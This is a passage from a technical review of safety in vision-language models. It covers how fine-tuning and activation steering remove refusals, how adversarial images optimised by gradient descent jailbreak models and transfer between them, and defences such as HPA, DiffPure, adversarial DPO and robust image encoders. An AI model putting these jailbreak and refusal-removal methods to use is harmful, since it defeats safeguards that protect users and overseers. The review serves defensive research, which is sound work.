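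The evaluation had 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The model answered each question three times. Another vision-language model scored each answer from 0 (no problem) to 100 (a catastrophic problem), and only the worst of the three counted. The scores measure how severe the bad answers to ordinary questions were, not how often the model refused or how often attacks succeeded.

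On the questions with photographs, the original Gemma scored 1.37. After harmful training with a LoRA of rank 128, it scored 70.71, compared with 41.19 on the text-only questions. Higher ranks did more damage, but the effect levelled off. The score with photographs was 39.12 at rank 8, and at rank 256 it was 71.38, barely higher than at rank 128. These scores count only the worst of three answers, which inflates them, but the average over all three was still 55.23 at rank 128.

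At rank 8, the text-only score was 1.19, so a developer who tested that model without images would have noticed almost nothing. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can seriously underestimate the damage, and for this model they clearly did. It is less clear whether the images themselves trigger the bad behaviour. All the harmful training examples included a photograph, so the test questions with photographs resemble them more than the text-only questions do, and the two sets of questions differ in content. The judge's instructions also count misdescribing an image as a form of misalignment, and a model can't make that mistake in a text-only test. In one example, the trained model described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture, and the answer scored 95.

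Gulati and Raval also diluted the harmful data with benign examples. They report a score of 39.12 when 10 per cent of the data was harmful, which would mean that this small share did more than half the damage. But the score and its margin of error are identical to those reported for the rank 8 model, which was a different experiment, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that safety degrades more when fine-tuning changes a larger share of the parameters. The effect of LoRA rank on Gemma fits that view, but Zong and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning contradicts it. The two results are compatible if the loss of safety depends on how thoroughly the model learns the harmful examples. A higher rank lets LoRA learn more of them, but full fine-tuning does not necessarily teach a model a few rare examples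 any better than LoRA does.

### Removing refusals without training

Refusals can also disappear while the weights stay the same. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) changed a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a request. This requires white-box access. Because the method isn't further training, it can't measure the effects of fine-tuning, but it gives some idea of how refusals work inside a model.

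Lee and colleagues tested models on SIUO, a set of 167 cases that each pair a harmless picture with a harmless question, like the unsafe cases in MSSBench. They first safety-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,400 examples, half of them refusals. This raised the share of safe responses on SIUO from 26.3 to 69.5 per cent for Qwen and from 13.2 to 73.7 per cent for LLaVA. Pragma-VL, a four-stage method with a dataset of about 123,000 items, reached 61.1 per cent on the same Qwen model.

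They then looked for directions in Qwen's activations that distinguish dangerous combinations from harmless ones. Several of the nine methods they tried separated the two almost perfectly, so the model evidently represented the difference. Yet removing the most accurate directions barely affected its refusals. The safe rate fell by 2.5 to 7.5 points, compared with 10.5 points when they removed a random direction. Removing the directions found by some other methods had larger effects, but it also made many responses incoherent.

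Lee and colleagues used 80 examples to find a direction in the models' activations that affects how likely they are to refuse rather than comply. Shifting the activations along it left only 18.7 per cent of Qwen's responses and 23.8 per cent of LLaVA's safe, though more than 99 per cent of responses remained coherent. The same shift weakened refusals of openly harmful text. Recognising harm and refusing to help therefore seem to be partly separate in these models. The exact size of Qwen's drop in safe responses is uncertain because its starting rate differs between the paper's experiments.

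Lee and colleagues propose this procedure as an audit. The attack lowered the safe rate of their own cheaply trained Qwen by 64.7 percentage points and those of the two Pragma-VL versions by 57.1 and 54.9. They take the larger drop as a sign that their model's training was shallower, but that model also started with a higher safe rate. Relative to the safe rates in the paper's first comparison, all three models fell by 92 or 93 per cent, so the audit barely distinguishes them.

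Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, reduced the loss from 64.7 to 22.4 points. Lee and colleagues applied it to the same layers and at the same strength as the attack. An actual defender would probably not know either, so the protection could be weaker in practice.

### What explains the loss?

Harmful training data is one of the better-tested explanations, including in multimodal models, but it can't account for everything. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on ordinary tasks alone raised the unsafe rate by almost 40 points, and adding a small amount of harmful data raised it by about 16 more.

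Another explanation is drift, where training for a new purpose happens to change weights that refusals depend on. This fits both the losses that remained after Zong and colleagues cleaned the data and Wang and colleagues' results. LLaVA-7B also lost some general helpfulness, with its score on text-only tests falling from Vicuna's 55.53 to 49.01. Similarly, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training two text-only language models on school mathematics problems substantially weakened their safety, though less than training on harmful data did.

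The model might instead have learned that it should always answer, since refusing is never the right response in Wang and colleagues' six tasks. LLaVA's greater readiness to answer XSTest's harmless questions fits this explanation and drift equally well. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a related effect in text models, where training a model to answer harmless requests it at first refuses can also make it comply with harmful ones. The multimodal experiments don't separate this learned habit from accidental damage, and both could contribute.

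In either case, a model may stop refusing even though it can still recognise harm. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training suppressed refusals in language models that take audio input but left their detection of harm intact. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found by changing activations, although nobody has shown that ordinary visual training disturbs the same direction.

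If refusals depend on only a small part of the model, minor changes could disable them. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence of this dependence in multimodal models, linking safe responses to particular attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input a layer draws on. Gulati and Raval likewise found that 10 dimensions held 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the harmful Gemma's activations. However, they analysed the trained model's activations, not how these differed from the original's, and a well-behaved model's activations may be similarly concentrated.

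SPPFT tries to preserve refusals by protecting a few "safety layers" that researchers identified in text models. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the average unsafe rate with SPPFT was 46.35 per cent, slightly higher than with no protection. The parts responsible for refusals may be elsewhere in a multimodal model, or refusals may not be concentrated in a few layers.

A related explanation comes from text models, where researchers found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If refusals depend on those opening words, training on a task that rewards immediate answers could quickly undo them. Zong, Wang and their colleagues did not measure refusals token by token, so this explanation is an inference for vision-language models. It is probably incomplete even for text models, because *Safety Offset Learning* describes an attack that gets past defences protecting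 only the opening words by training a model to begin with a refusal and then comply.

Some vision-language models answer harmful requests because their safety training never covered images, rather than because later training undid it. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, sent LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,110 harmful requests with and without a harmless picture, which the model did not need in order to answer. It responded unsafely to 61.53 per cent of the requests with the picture and 1.91 per cent without it. Even with a blank image, the rate was 56.87 per cent. The model's weights were the same each time, so changes to them can't explain the difference. The judge counted only refusals as safe, which may have overstated the unsafe rates somewhat. On a second set of requests, all known jailbreak prompts, the gap was much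 smaller, with unsafe rates of 21.52 per cent with a picture and 12.73 per cent without.

Liu and colleagues found that adding an image moves the model's activations away from the region that text-only requests occupy. Subtracting an estimate of this shift cut the unsafe rate on the first set from 61.53 per cent to as low as 3.15 per cent, with no further training. The model had evidently kept much of its ability to refuse but did not use it when an image was present. The subtraction also lowered the model's scores on two tests of general ability by about two points, though neither test was designed to detect over-refusal.

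Later work on other models supports this account. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) attributes Qwen2-VL's failures to visual features that obscure signs of danger, rather than to missing safety knowledge in the language model. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) proposes bringing image and text representations closer together during pretraining, which would address the problem before a model learns any visual tasks.

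Missing coverage can't explain the original XSTest result, which involved no images, or the loss in Wang and colleagues' model, which had learned to refuse requests with images. So missing coverage and the loss of learned refusals are separate problems in vision-language models. Comparing a language model on text with its multimodal successor on images would mix the two.

### Keeping refusals during later training

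#### Adding safety data

The simplest defence is to include safety examples in the new training data. When Zong and colleagues added VLGuard to the visual training data of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, LoRA no longer had a disadvantage and worked about as well as full fine-tuning. They also varied the number of VLGuard images from 100 to 2,000. A small number was enough to improve refusals of plain harmful requests, but more examples gave better protection when an added instruction pushed the model to comply.

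Training on safety data can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and this over-refusal can be much higher in newer models. Besides the VLGuard result for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, Shayegani and colleagues cite a result for the same model trained on a second dataset, Think-in-Safety. Its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests rose from 21 to 64 per cent.

Training on harmless examples afterwards can repair some of the damage but may not restore the original model. Gulati and Raval trained their damaged Gemma on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject, and its score fell from 70.71 to 40.79, still well above the original model's 1.37.

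#### Screening the data

Screening a customer's data for harmful examples is worthwhile, because even 0.1 per cent of harmful data did a lot of damage in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But if every harmful example had been removed, the model would still have had the 42.56 per cent unsafe rate that followed ordinary training.

Screening also depends on harmful examples looking harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* describes work on text models in which training on entirely harmless requests and answers still weakened refusals. In other work, attackers encoded harmful material so that each example appeared innocent. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes selecting examples by their gradients, which show how each example would change the model. This addresses the right problem, since even harmless content can produce a damaging update, but this work also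 concerns text models.

#### Limiting changes to the weights

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of preserving a model's earlier behaviour. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Replay mixes in stored examples from those tasks, apparently without the original safety data. Safe Delta, a method from text models, adjusts the weight changes after training in order to preserve safety. Their own method, Harmonious Parameter Adaptation (HPA), also works after training and compares the weights before and after each task. It gives every weight a safety score:

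$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{(W^{\text{old}}_{ij} - W^{\text{new}}_{ij})^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}, \qquad H = 2X^\top X$$

Here W is a layer's weight matrix and X contains the layer's activations on a few harmful examples, paired with safe responses from the safety-trained model. A weight scores highly if it changed a lot and the layer's output on these examples is sensitive to it. HPA averages the scores over each column of the matrix and restores some high-scoring columns to their old values, about 15 per cent of all columns in the first layers and 5 per cent in the last. If a column also matters for the new task, HPA balances its importance for safety against its importance for that task. It then adjusts the remaining changes to reduce interference with earlier tasks. The procedure needs only eight safety examples.

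The table gives the average unsafe rate after all six tasks, with and without harmful examples in the data. The last column is the average task score with ordinary data, where higher is better.

| Method | Unsafe, ordinary data (%) | Unsafe, 0.1% harmful data (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.56 | 58.22 | 65.68 |
| EWC | 42.35 | 59.45 | 65.85 |
| Replay | 31.07 | 55.46 | 69.25 |
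| Safe Delta | 5.02 | 24.26 | 73.32 |
| HPA | 4.75 | 7.22 | 75.73 |

HPA was only slightly better than Safe Delta with ordinary data, but much better when the data included harmful examples. Restoring the columns that mattered most for safety, without HPA's other steps, reduced the unsafe rate from 58.22 to 6.02 per cent. This suggests that much of the damage is in a limited part of the weights. A comparison with randomly chosen columns would strengthen that conclusion.

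HPA's higher task score mostly reflects better retention of earlier tasks. On the last task, reading text in photographs, the model scored 52.36 with HPA and 56.60 with no defence, so preserving refusals slightly reduced performance on the newest task. Wang and colleagues tested safety only on harmful inputs and did not measure whether HPA also increases over-refusal.

The poor results for EWC and replay differ from results with text models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that methods for reducing forgetting preserved refusals well in three language models, even when the new training data included harmful examples. The best was DER, which replays stored examples together with the model's earlier outputs. Replay may need to include safety examples to protect refusals, which would explain some of the difference.

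All these defences work only if whoever runs the training applies them. A fine-tuning service could apply HPA to every customer's model, and a hospital could use it to avoid accidental damage. Someone who downloads a model to remove its refusals can leave the defence out.

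## Do refusals hold against images optimised to break them?

An adversarial image can get past a model's refusals without changing the model's weights. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and the earliest studies, from 2023, used models that are now obsolete. Researchers still use the attacks from those studies to test new defences.

### Why images suit optimisation

Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255, so an attacker can follow the gradients by changing these numbers in steps too small to notice. Gradients can also be computed for the vectors that represent text tokens, but following one usually leads to a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

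Images also give an attacker many more possible inputs than text does. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model that converts a picture 224 pixels square into 32 tokens. There are about $10^{362,507}$ possible pictures of that size, but only $10^{128}$ ways to choose 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The difference is enormous, even though the counts exaggerate it because many of those pictures would look the same to the model.

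The attacker's general objective is:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta,\; q)$$

Here x is the original image, q is the typed request, y is the answer the attacker wants, and δ is the change to the image, with one number for every pixel value. The probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to the answer is p_θ. The expression under "max" limits the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖_∞, to ε. If ε is 16/255, for example, no value may move by more than 16 of the 255 levels, or about 6 per cent of the range. The result, δ*, is the change that makes the answer most probable within that limit.

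Small changes can have a large combined effect because there are so many of them. Suppose moving any value by one level, in the right direction, multiplies the probability of the answer by 1.0001. A picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so moving them all by one level would multiply the probability by more than 3 million if the effects simply compounded. Real models are less regular, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradients and repeats, cutting back any change that goes over the limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

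How much the limit ε on changes to the image matters depends on the attacker. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish a malicious user, who wants a forbidden answer, from a malicious third party, who plants harmful input where someone else's assistant will read it. The third party may need an image that looks ordinary, but the user has no reason to hide the changes and can submit an image that looks like static. For the user, ε measures how small a change is enough but doesn't restrict what they can submit.

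### The first attacks

Qi and colleagues used white-box access to build a single image that would work with many requests. They optimised the image, with no typed text alongside it, to raise the total log-probability of 66 hateful sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general, and did not optimise it for any of the requests. They then combined the image with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten responses to each from the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, and checked by hand whether the responses contained the harmful content.

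The table gives the percentage of responses that did. The images with a limit started as a photograph of a panda, and the one without a limit started as random noise.

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial image, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial image, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
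| Adversarial image, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Adversarial image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text, no limit | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The 66 sentences were not about disinformation or ordinary crime, yet the model became more compliant in those categories too. Qi and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen model to a new task by optimising its input instead of its weights. On this view, the image has roughly the same effect as a short run of harmful fine-tuning. The spread to other subjects resembles what Gulati and Raval found when they trained Gemma on stereotypes about faces.

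MiniGPT-4 was an easy target because it complied with half the requests about violence even when the image was ordinary. Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model with much more thorough safety training. They gave it 1,225 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark that tend to draw toxic continuations. With an adversarial image, 52.3 per cent of its continuations were toxic, compared with 9.2 per cent with an ordinary image. Stronger safety training therefore did not protect the model, although writing a toxic continuation is different from answering a request that it would normally refuse.

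The last row of the table comes from a text attack with the same objective and the same number of tokens as the image. It took about 12 times as much computation but worked less well in every category, and it made the model less likely to help with violence than with no attack. Qi and colleagues did not conclude that text is inherently safer, because better methods of searching over words might make text attacks as effective as image attacks.

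Carlini and colleagues found good evidence that text attacks were failing because their search methods were weak. Two existing attacks, which could alter up to 30 tokens, made the language model Vicuna produce chosen toxic words in at most 8 per cent of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers tried the same attacks on a task with a known solution. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a much smaller model, produce an unlikely word, and then checked whether the attacks could find any such input. The better attack succeeded in 11.1 per cent of the tests, and in 30.6 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure against Vicuna was little evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that stronger text attacks would succeed, and Zou and colleagues published one the same year.

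Image attacks needed no such improvement. Carlini and colleagues used them to try to make four versions of three open models (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter) begin their answers with chosen toxic phrases, and succeeded every time. They set no effective limit on how much the images could change and measured the size of the change afterwards. The average was smallest for LLaVA, at 0.86, and largest for LLaMA Adapter, at 3.91. These figures measure the total change across the image, so they are not comparable with ε. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but their averages are only three to five times as large as LLaVA's.

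Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chosen phrase appeared anywhere in the output, so their 100 per cent success rate overstates the danger. Getting a model to swear is easier than getting useful instructions from it. They also got one model to answer a question about getting away with murder, but they describe its advice as rather poor and attribute this to the model's limited ability. A more capable model with equally weak defences would be more dangerous.

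#### Safety-tuned models under attack

The models in these studies had learned to refuse from text, so training on images might have made their refusals harder to break. Zong and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their VLGuard paper, using Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with pixel changes limited to 16/255. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier labelled toxic in at least one way.

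| Model | Ordinary image | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.01 | 49.05 |
| Mixed VLGuard training | 19.33 | 41.50 |
| Post-hoc VLGuard training | 15.17 | 37.90 |

The tuned models became more harmful under attack but remained safer than the original, as Zong and colleagues conclude. However, the attack cut the post-hoc model's advantage over the original by about half, from 24 percentage points to 11. Under attack, both tuned models were about as toxic as the original was with an ordinary picture.

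This seems to have been an adaptive test, since Zong and colleagues attribute the increase to the attacker's ability to use the tuned model's own gradients. The result is a more realistic estimate of VLGuard's protection against a white-box attacker than the near-zero rates on its own test set. But it covers only one limit, and the classifier measured toxic language, not whether the model refused. VLGuard held up better against a black-box attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. That attack's success rate fell from 62 per cent to 34 per cent after post-hoc training and 20 per cent after mixed training.

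### Do the images work on other models?

An attacker with a model's weights could simply fine-tune it, so adversarial images matter most if they also work on models whose weights are private.

Qi and colleagues tested their images on all three models and reported that they transferred substantially. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, with a row for each model used to build the image and a column for each model that received it.

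| Image built on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA (LLaMA-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary image) | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA (LLaMA-2) | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

All the transferred images increased toxicity, but these figures overstate how well the attack transfers. For each pair of models, Qi and colleagues reported the most successful of four images with different limits, and an attacker who couldn't see the target's outputs wouldn't know which one to choose. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP are also similar, since both use the same frozen Vicuna language model and a CLIP-based image encoder. Images built on either of them raised the other's toxicity by 18 to 23 points. The same two models' images raised toxicity by only 9 to 11 points on LLaVA, which has a different and better-trained language model, compared with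 43 points for an image built on LLaVA itself.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Schaeffer's team found that adversarial images transferred poorly between different vision-language models, even when optimised against several models at once. Results improved when the models in the group were highly similar. The poor transfer was surprising because adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and optimised text often transfers between language models.

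Wang and colleagues (not the group that developed HPA) started from the exception for similar models. Many companies fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. In this study, the attacker has white-box access to the public model but does not know how a company trained its version and cannot query that version while building the image.

An ordinary adversarial image optimised on a public model often fails against a private fine-tuned version, because it exploits the public model's exact weights and fine-tuning changes them. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found earlier that a text suffix optimised on the original LLaVA rarely worked after VLGuard training. Simulated Ensemble Attack tries to get around this by adding random noise to the image encoder's weights at every optimisation step. The image then has to work on many slightly different versions of the public model,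 one of which may resemble the private one. The attacker also adds an instruction to the typed request that tells the model to begin its answer by agreeing.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on fine-tuned versions of the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL models. They trained some on about 205,000 general question-and-answer pairs and others on MIS, Ding and colleagues' two-image safety dataset. The attack succeeded more than 86.5 per cent of the time across the variants, including those trained for safety. On RealToxicityPrompts, about 49.5 per cent of the outputs were toxic.

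A fine-tuned model might also comply because the fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. Wang and colleagues allow for this by counting an attack as successful only if the answer contains the exact agreeing phrase the attacker chose and no stock refusal. But the typed instruction includes a request for the same phrase. Adding an instruction of this kind made the original LLaVA-1.5-7B answer most AdvBench requests even without an image. The 86.5 per cent success rate for Qwen2-VL therefore probably reflects both the wording and the image. The 520 test requests and the 50 requests used to build the image also both come from AdvBench.

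#### Reconciling the results

These results are compatible because the two papers tested different relationships between the attacker's model and the target. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly tried to transfer images between models with different designs and training, while Wang and colleagues used descendants of a single model. In two of Wang and colleagues' four training set-ups, the image encoder stayed frozen, so the private model contained the same encoder the attacker had worked on. The other two set-ups are a harder test because the encoder also changed. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary PGD images rarely transferred even between these closely related models, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' result.

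Qi and colleagues also measured success differently, by counting toxic continuations. A model can become somewhat more toxic and still refuse every request it used to refuse. Their results show that adversarial images affect related models, but not that the images reliably defeat those models' refusals.

Some attacks avoid the problem by targeting only the image encoder, which many models share. The survey by Li and colleagues describes *Jailbreak in Pieces*, which changes an image so that its representation resembles that of harmful content. The attack then only needs the rest of the system to respond as it usually does to harmful images. The survey also covers attacks that optimise an image to keep working after visual transformations, which improves transfer. However, many of the attacks it covers are meant to make the model misread a picture, and success at that does not imply that a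 refusal would fail.

A company that fine-tunes a well-known open model therefore has more reason to worry about transferred images than one that trains a model from scratch. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private helps less if an attacker can guess which model they came from. For a model that isn't related to any public one, current evidence suggests that images optimised on other models are an unreliable attack. A hosted product may also have separate filters that attacks such as Multi-Faceted Attack have to get past.

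### Cleaning the image

One possible defence is to disrupt the attacker's changes to an image before the model receives it. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a clean version. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial pattern so that the reconstruction restores only what belongs in a natural image.

The defence worked well on the image optimised without a limit on how much its pixels could change. MiniGPT-4's toxic outputs fell from 66.0 per cent to between 31.0 and 33.8 per cent, depending on the amount of noise, which is slightly below the rate with an ordinary image. Oddly, the defence worked less well on the image with the smallest limit, 16/255, where the rate fell from 53.6 per cent to between 37.5 and 49.8 per cent.

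Qi and colleagues had optimised the images against MiniGPT-4 alone, so this was not an adaptive test. An attacker who knew about the cleaning step could try to find an image that still worked after it. The experiment shows that DiffPure can stop existing images, which is useful against someone who copies them from the internet, but it doesn't show how much harder DiffPure would make a new attack.

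### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training generates attacks while the model is learning and trains the model to behave well in spite of them. Its objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

Here f_θ is the model, y is now the answer the developer wants, L is the loss on that answer and Δ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, such as all those within a chosen ε. Training searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss (the "max"), then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed image (the "min"). The attack has to be recomputed as the weights change, because an image that fooled the model at the start of training may not fool it later.

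Qi and colleagues doubted that this method would help. They thought it required too much computation for large language models, and pointed out that it usually assumes small changes to the image, a limit that a malicious user can ignore. Later work has weakened the objection about computation, at least for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the objection about small changes still applies.

#### Adversary-Aware DPO

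Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) combined adversarial training with direct preference optimisation in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, which they describe as the first use of adversarial training for the safety of vision-language models. In the first of two stages, they search for a change to each training image that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible, and train the model to refuse when given the changed image. They also train it on ordinary examples to preserve its usefulness.

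In the second stage, this model becomes the frozen reference for DPO. The loss has the same form as before, but the ratio for the preferred answer is now:

$$\rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x + \delta^*,\; q)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_w \mid x,\; q)}$$

The preferred answer y_w is a refusal, and π_AT is its probability under the adversarially trained reference model. The ratio ρ_l for the harmful answer has the same form. The model being trained receives the attacked image, while the reference receives the original. To reduce the loss, the model has to favour refusal on the attacked image more strongly than the reference does on the original.

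Weng and colleagues trained with LoRA and needed only 200 harmful examples and 500 ordinary ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, each training iteration took 227 seconds, compared with 45 for ordinary DPO, because of the repeated search for attacks.

The test used 200 harmful requests and an attack that optimises a separate image for each one. The table shows the attack's success rate and the score on MM-Vet, a test of general vision-language ability where higher is better. The last column shows results from training on answers that explain why a request is unsafe instead of repeating one short refusal.

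| Model and measure | Original | Ordinary DPO | Adversary-Aware DPO, short refusals | Adversary-Aware DPO, reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success (%) | 84.0 | 33.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-Vet | 29.9 | 28.9 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| InternVL2-8B, attack success (%) | 65.5 | 33.5 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| InternVL2-8B, MM-Vet | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attack success (%) | 31.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
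| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MM-Vet | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.6 | 61.6 |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals did much worse. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts written inside images from 22.2 to 0.5 per cent, but that of the optimised images only from 84 to 76 per cent. A developer who tested only the first kind of attack would have thought the model much safer than it was.

On the newest model, Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary DPO had already removed most of the risk in this test. Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate by another 6.5 points, but also lowered the MM-Vet score by 7.6 points when the training answers were short refusals. Using reasoned answers written by GPT-4o reduced that loss to 2.6 points. Weng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the model refusing harmless requests. Ding and colleagues found the same problem with VLGuard's short refusals, and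 a similar change to the answers recovered most of the lost ability there too.

It is hard to say how far to trust the near-zero rates, because Weng and colleagues call the attack white-box but don't state whether they optimised new images against each trained model. If they reused images built for the original model, the test was not adaptive, and part of the improvement could be due to poor transfer. The attack still succeeded 76 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, which may mean that they did build new images, since old ones often fail on a fine-tuned model. But it could also mean that a LoRA trained on a few hundred examples changed LLaVA too little to disrupt the old images.

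Weng and colleagues also tried adding the changes to the model's internal activations instead of the image, much as Lee and colleagues did with latent adversarial training. This was somewhat less effective against adversarial images. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the attack succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent after training on changed images. They suggest that changes to the image resemble real attacks more closely, which seems plausible because their test attack also changed the image.

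#### More robust image encoders

Developers can also train the image encoder alone, so that it represents an attacked picture in almost the same way as the original. FARE, a method by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), does this for CLIP. Its objective, as Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AdPO*, is to minimise the distance between the representations of clean and attacked images:

$$\min_\phi \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \lVert \phi(x + \delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \rVert^2$$

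Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ_org is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. Training requires no harmful requests or refusals, and developers can replace LLaVA's encoder with the new one without retraining the language model. At best, the approach makes the model respond to an attacked image as it would have responded to the clean one. It does not teach the model to refuse, so a model that already answers harmful requests accompanied by ordinary pictures would continue to do so.

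AdPO is a separate method from Adversary-Aware DPO, despite the similar name. It also changes only the image encoder, but trains it as part of a small vision-language model. That model describes a clean image and an attacked version of it, and its description of the clean image becomes the preferred answer. A second loss trains the model to give the same description for the attacked image. The trained encoder then goes into a larger model. Training uses a language model with only 450 million parameters, which keeps the compute required close to that of earlier methods.

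The table compares encoders inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three result columns give caption scores on the COCO image collection, and the last three give accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures. AdvSimplex is another recent method for training a robust encoder. All three robust encoders in the table were trained on image changes of up to 2/255.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
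|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| AdvSimplex | 111.5 | 55.8 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 38.4 | 26.1 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

With the original encoder, tiny changes to an image made LLaVA almost useless. FARE recovered much of its ability under attack but lost 2.8 points of accuracy on clean VQAv2 images. AdPO recovered more and lost only 0.9 points. This improves on the usual trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy, although an attack at 4/255 still halved the AdPO version's accuracy.

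Liu and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to produce five chosen sentences, including fake news and a false medical diagnosis, using 20 images for each. The attack could use up to 10,000 optimisation steps, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. It succeeded in all 100 attempts with the original encoder, 3 with FARE and none with AdPO. The difference between FARE and AdPO could easily be chance, but both methods clearly made this attack much harder.

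These attacks appear to use the gradients of the model with its new encoder, which would mean they take the defence into account. AdPO also reports that the encoder remained robust to five other attacks, some of them designed specifically for vision-language models. But the paper uses standard attacks rather than one designed to exploit AdPO's particular weaknesses, so a determined attacker might do better.

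None of these encoder tests measured refusals. They are most relevant to Carlini and colleagues' malicious third party, who might hide a small change in a picture so that a hospital's assistant misreads it. They offer much less reassurance about a malicious user, who can change a picture by any amount. Even the strongest attack in the table changed each pixel value by at most a quarter of the smallest limit that Qi and colleagues used to break MiniGPT-4's refusals.

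## How are image generators trained to withhold content?

An image generator's denoising process always ends in a picture, so the generator can't refuse a request in writing. Even a string of random letters tends to produce a coherent image (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*). Training a generator to withhold something therefore means changing which picture it produces.

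A developer could train the model to answer unsafe prompts with a black image. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, tested this and two alternatives on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open generator that researchers still use for such tests. They trained one version to draw the black image, another to draw the unsafe picture under a warning sign, and a third to draw a similar but harmless picture. Given unsafe prompts, the black-image version drew pictures that classifiers flagged 21 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the warning-sign version and 7 per cent for the harmless-picture version. Training on the black image also noticeably reduced quality on ordinary prompts, perhaps because it is so unlike anything the network normally draws. The warning-sign version's training images still contained the unsafe picture, which may explain its middling result. Most methods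 train the model to draw some other plausible picture.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

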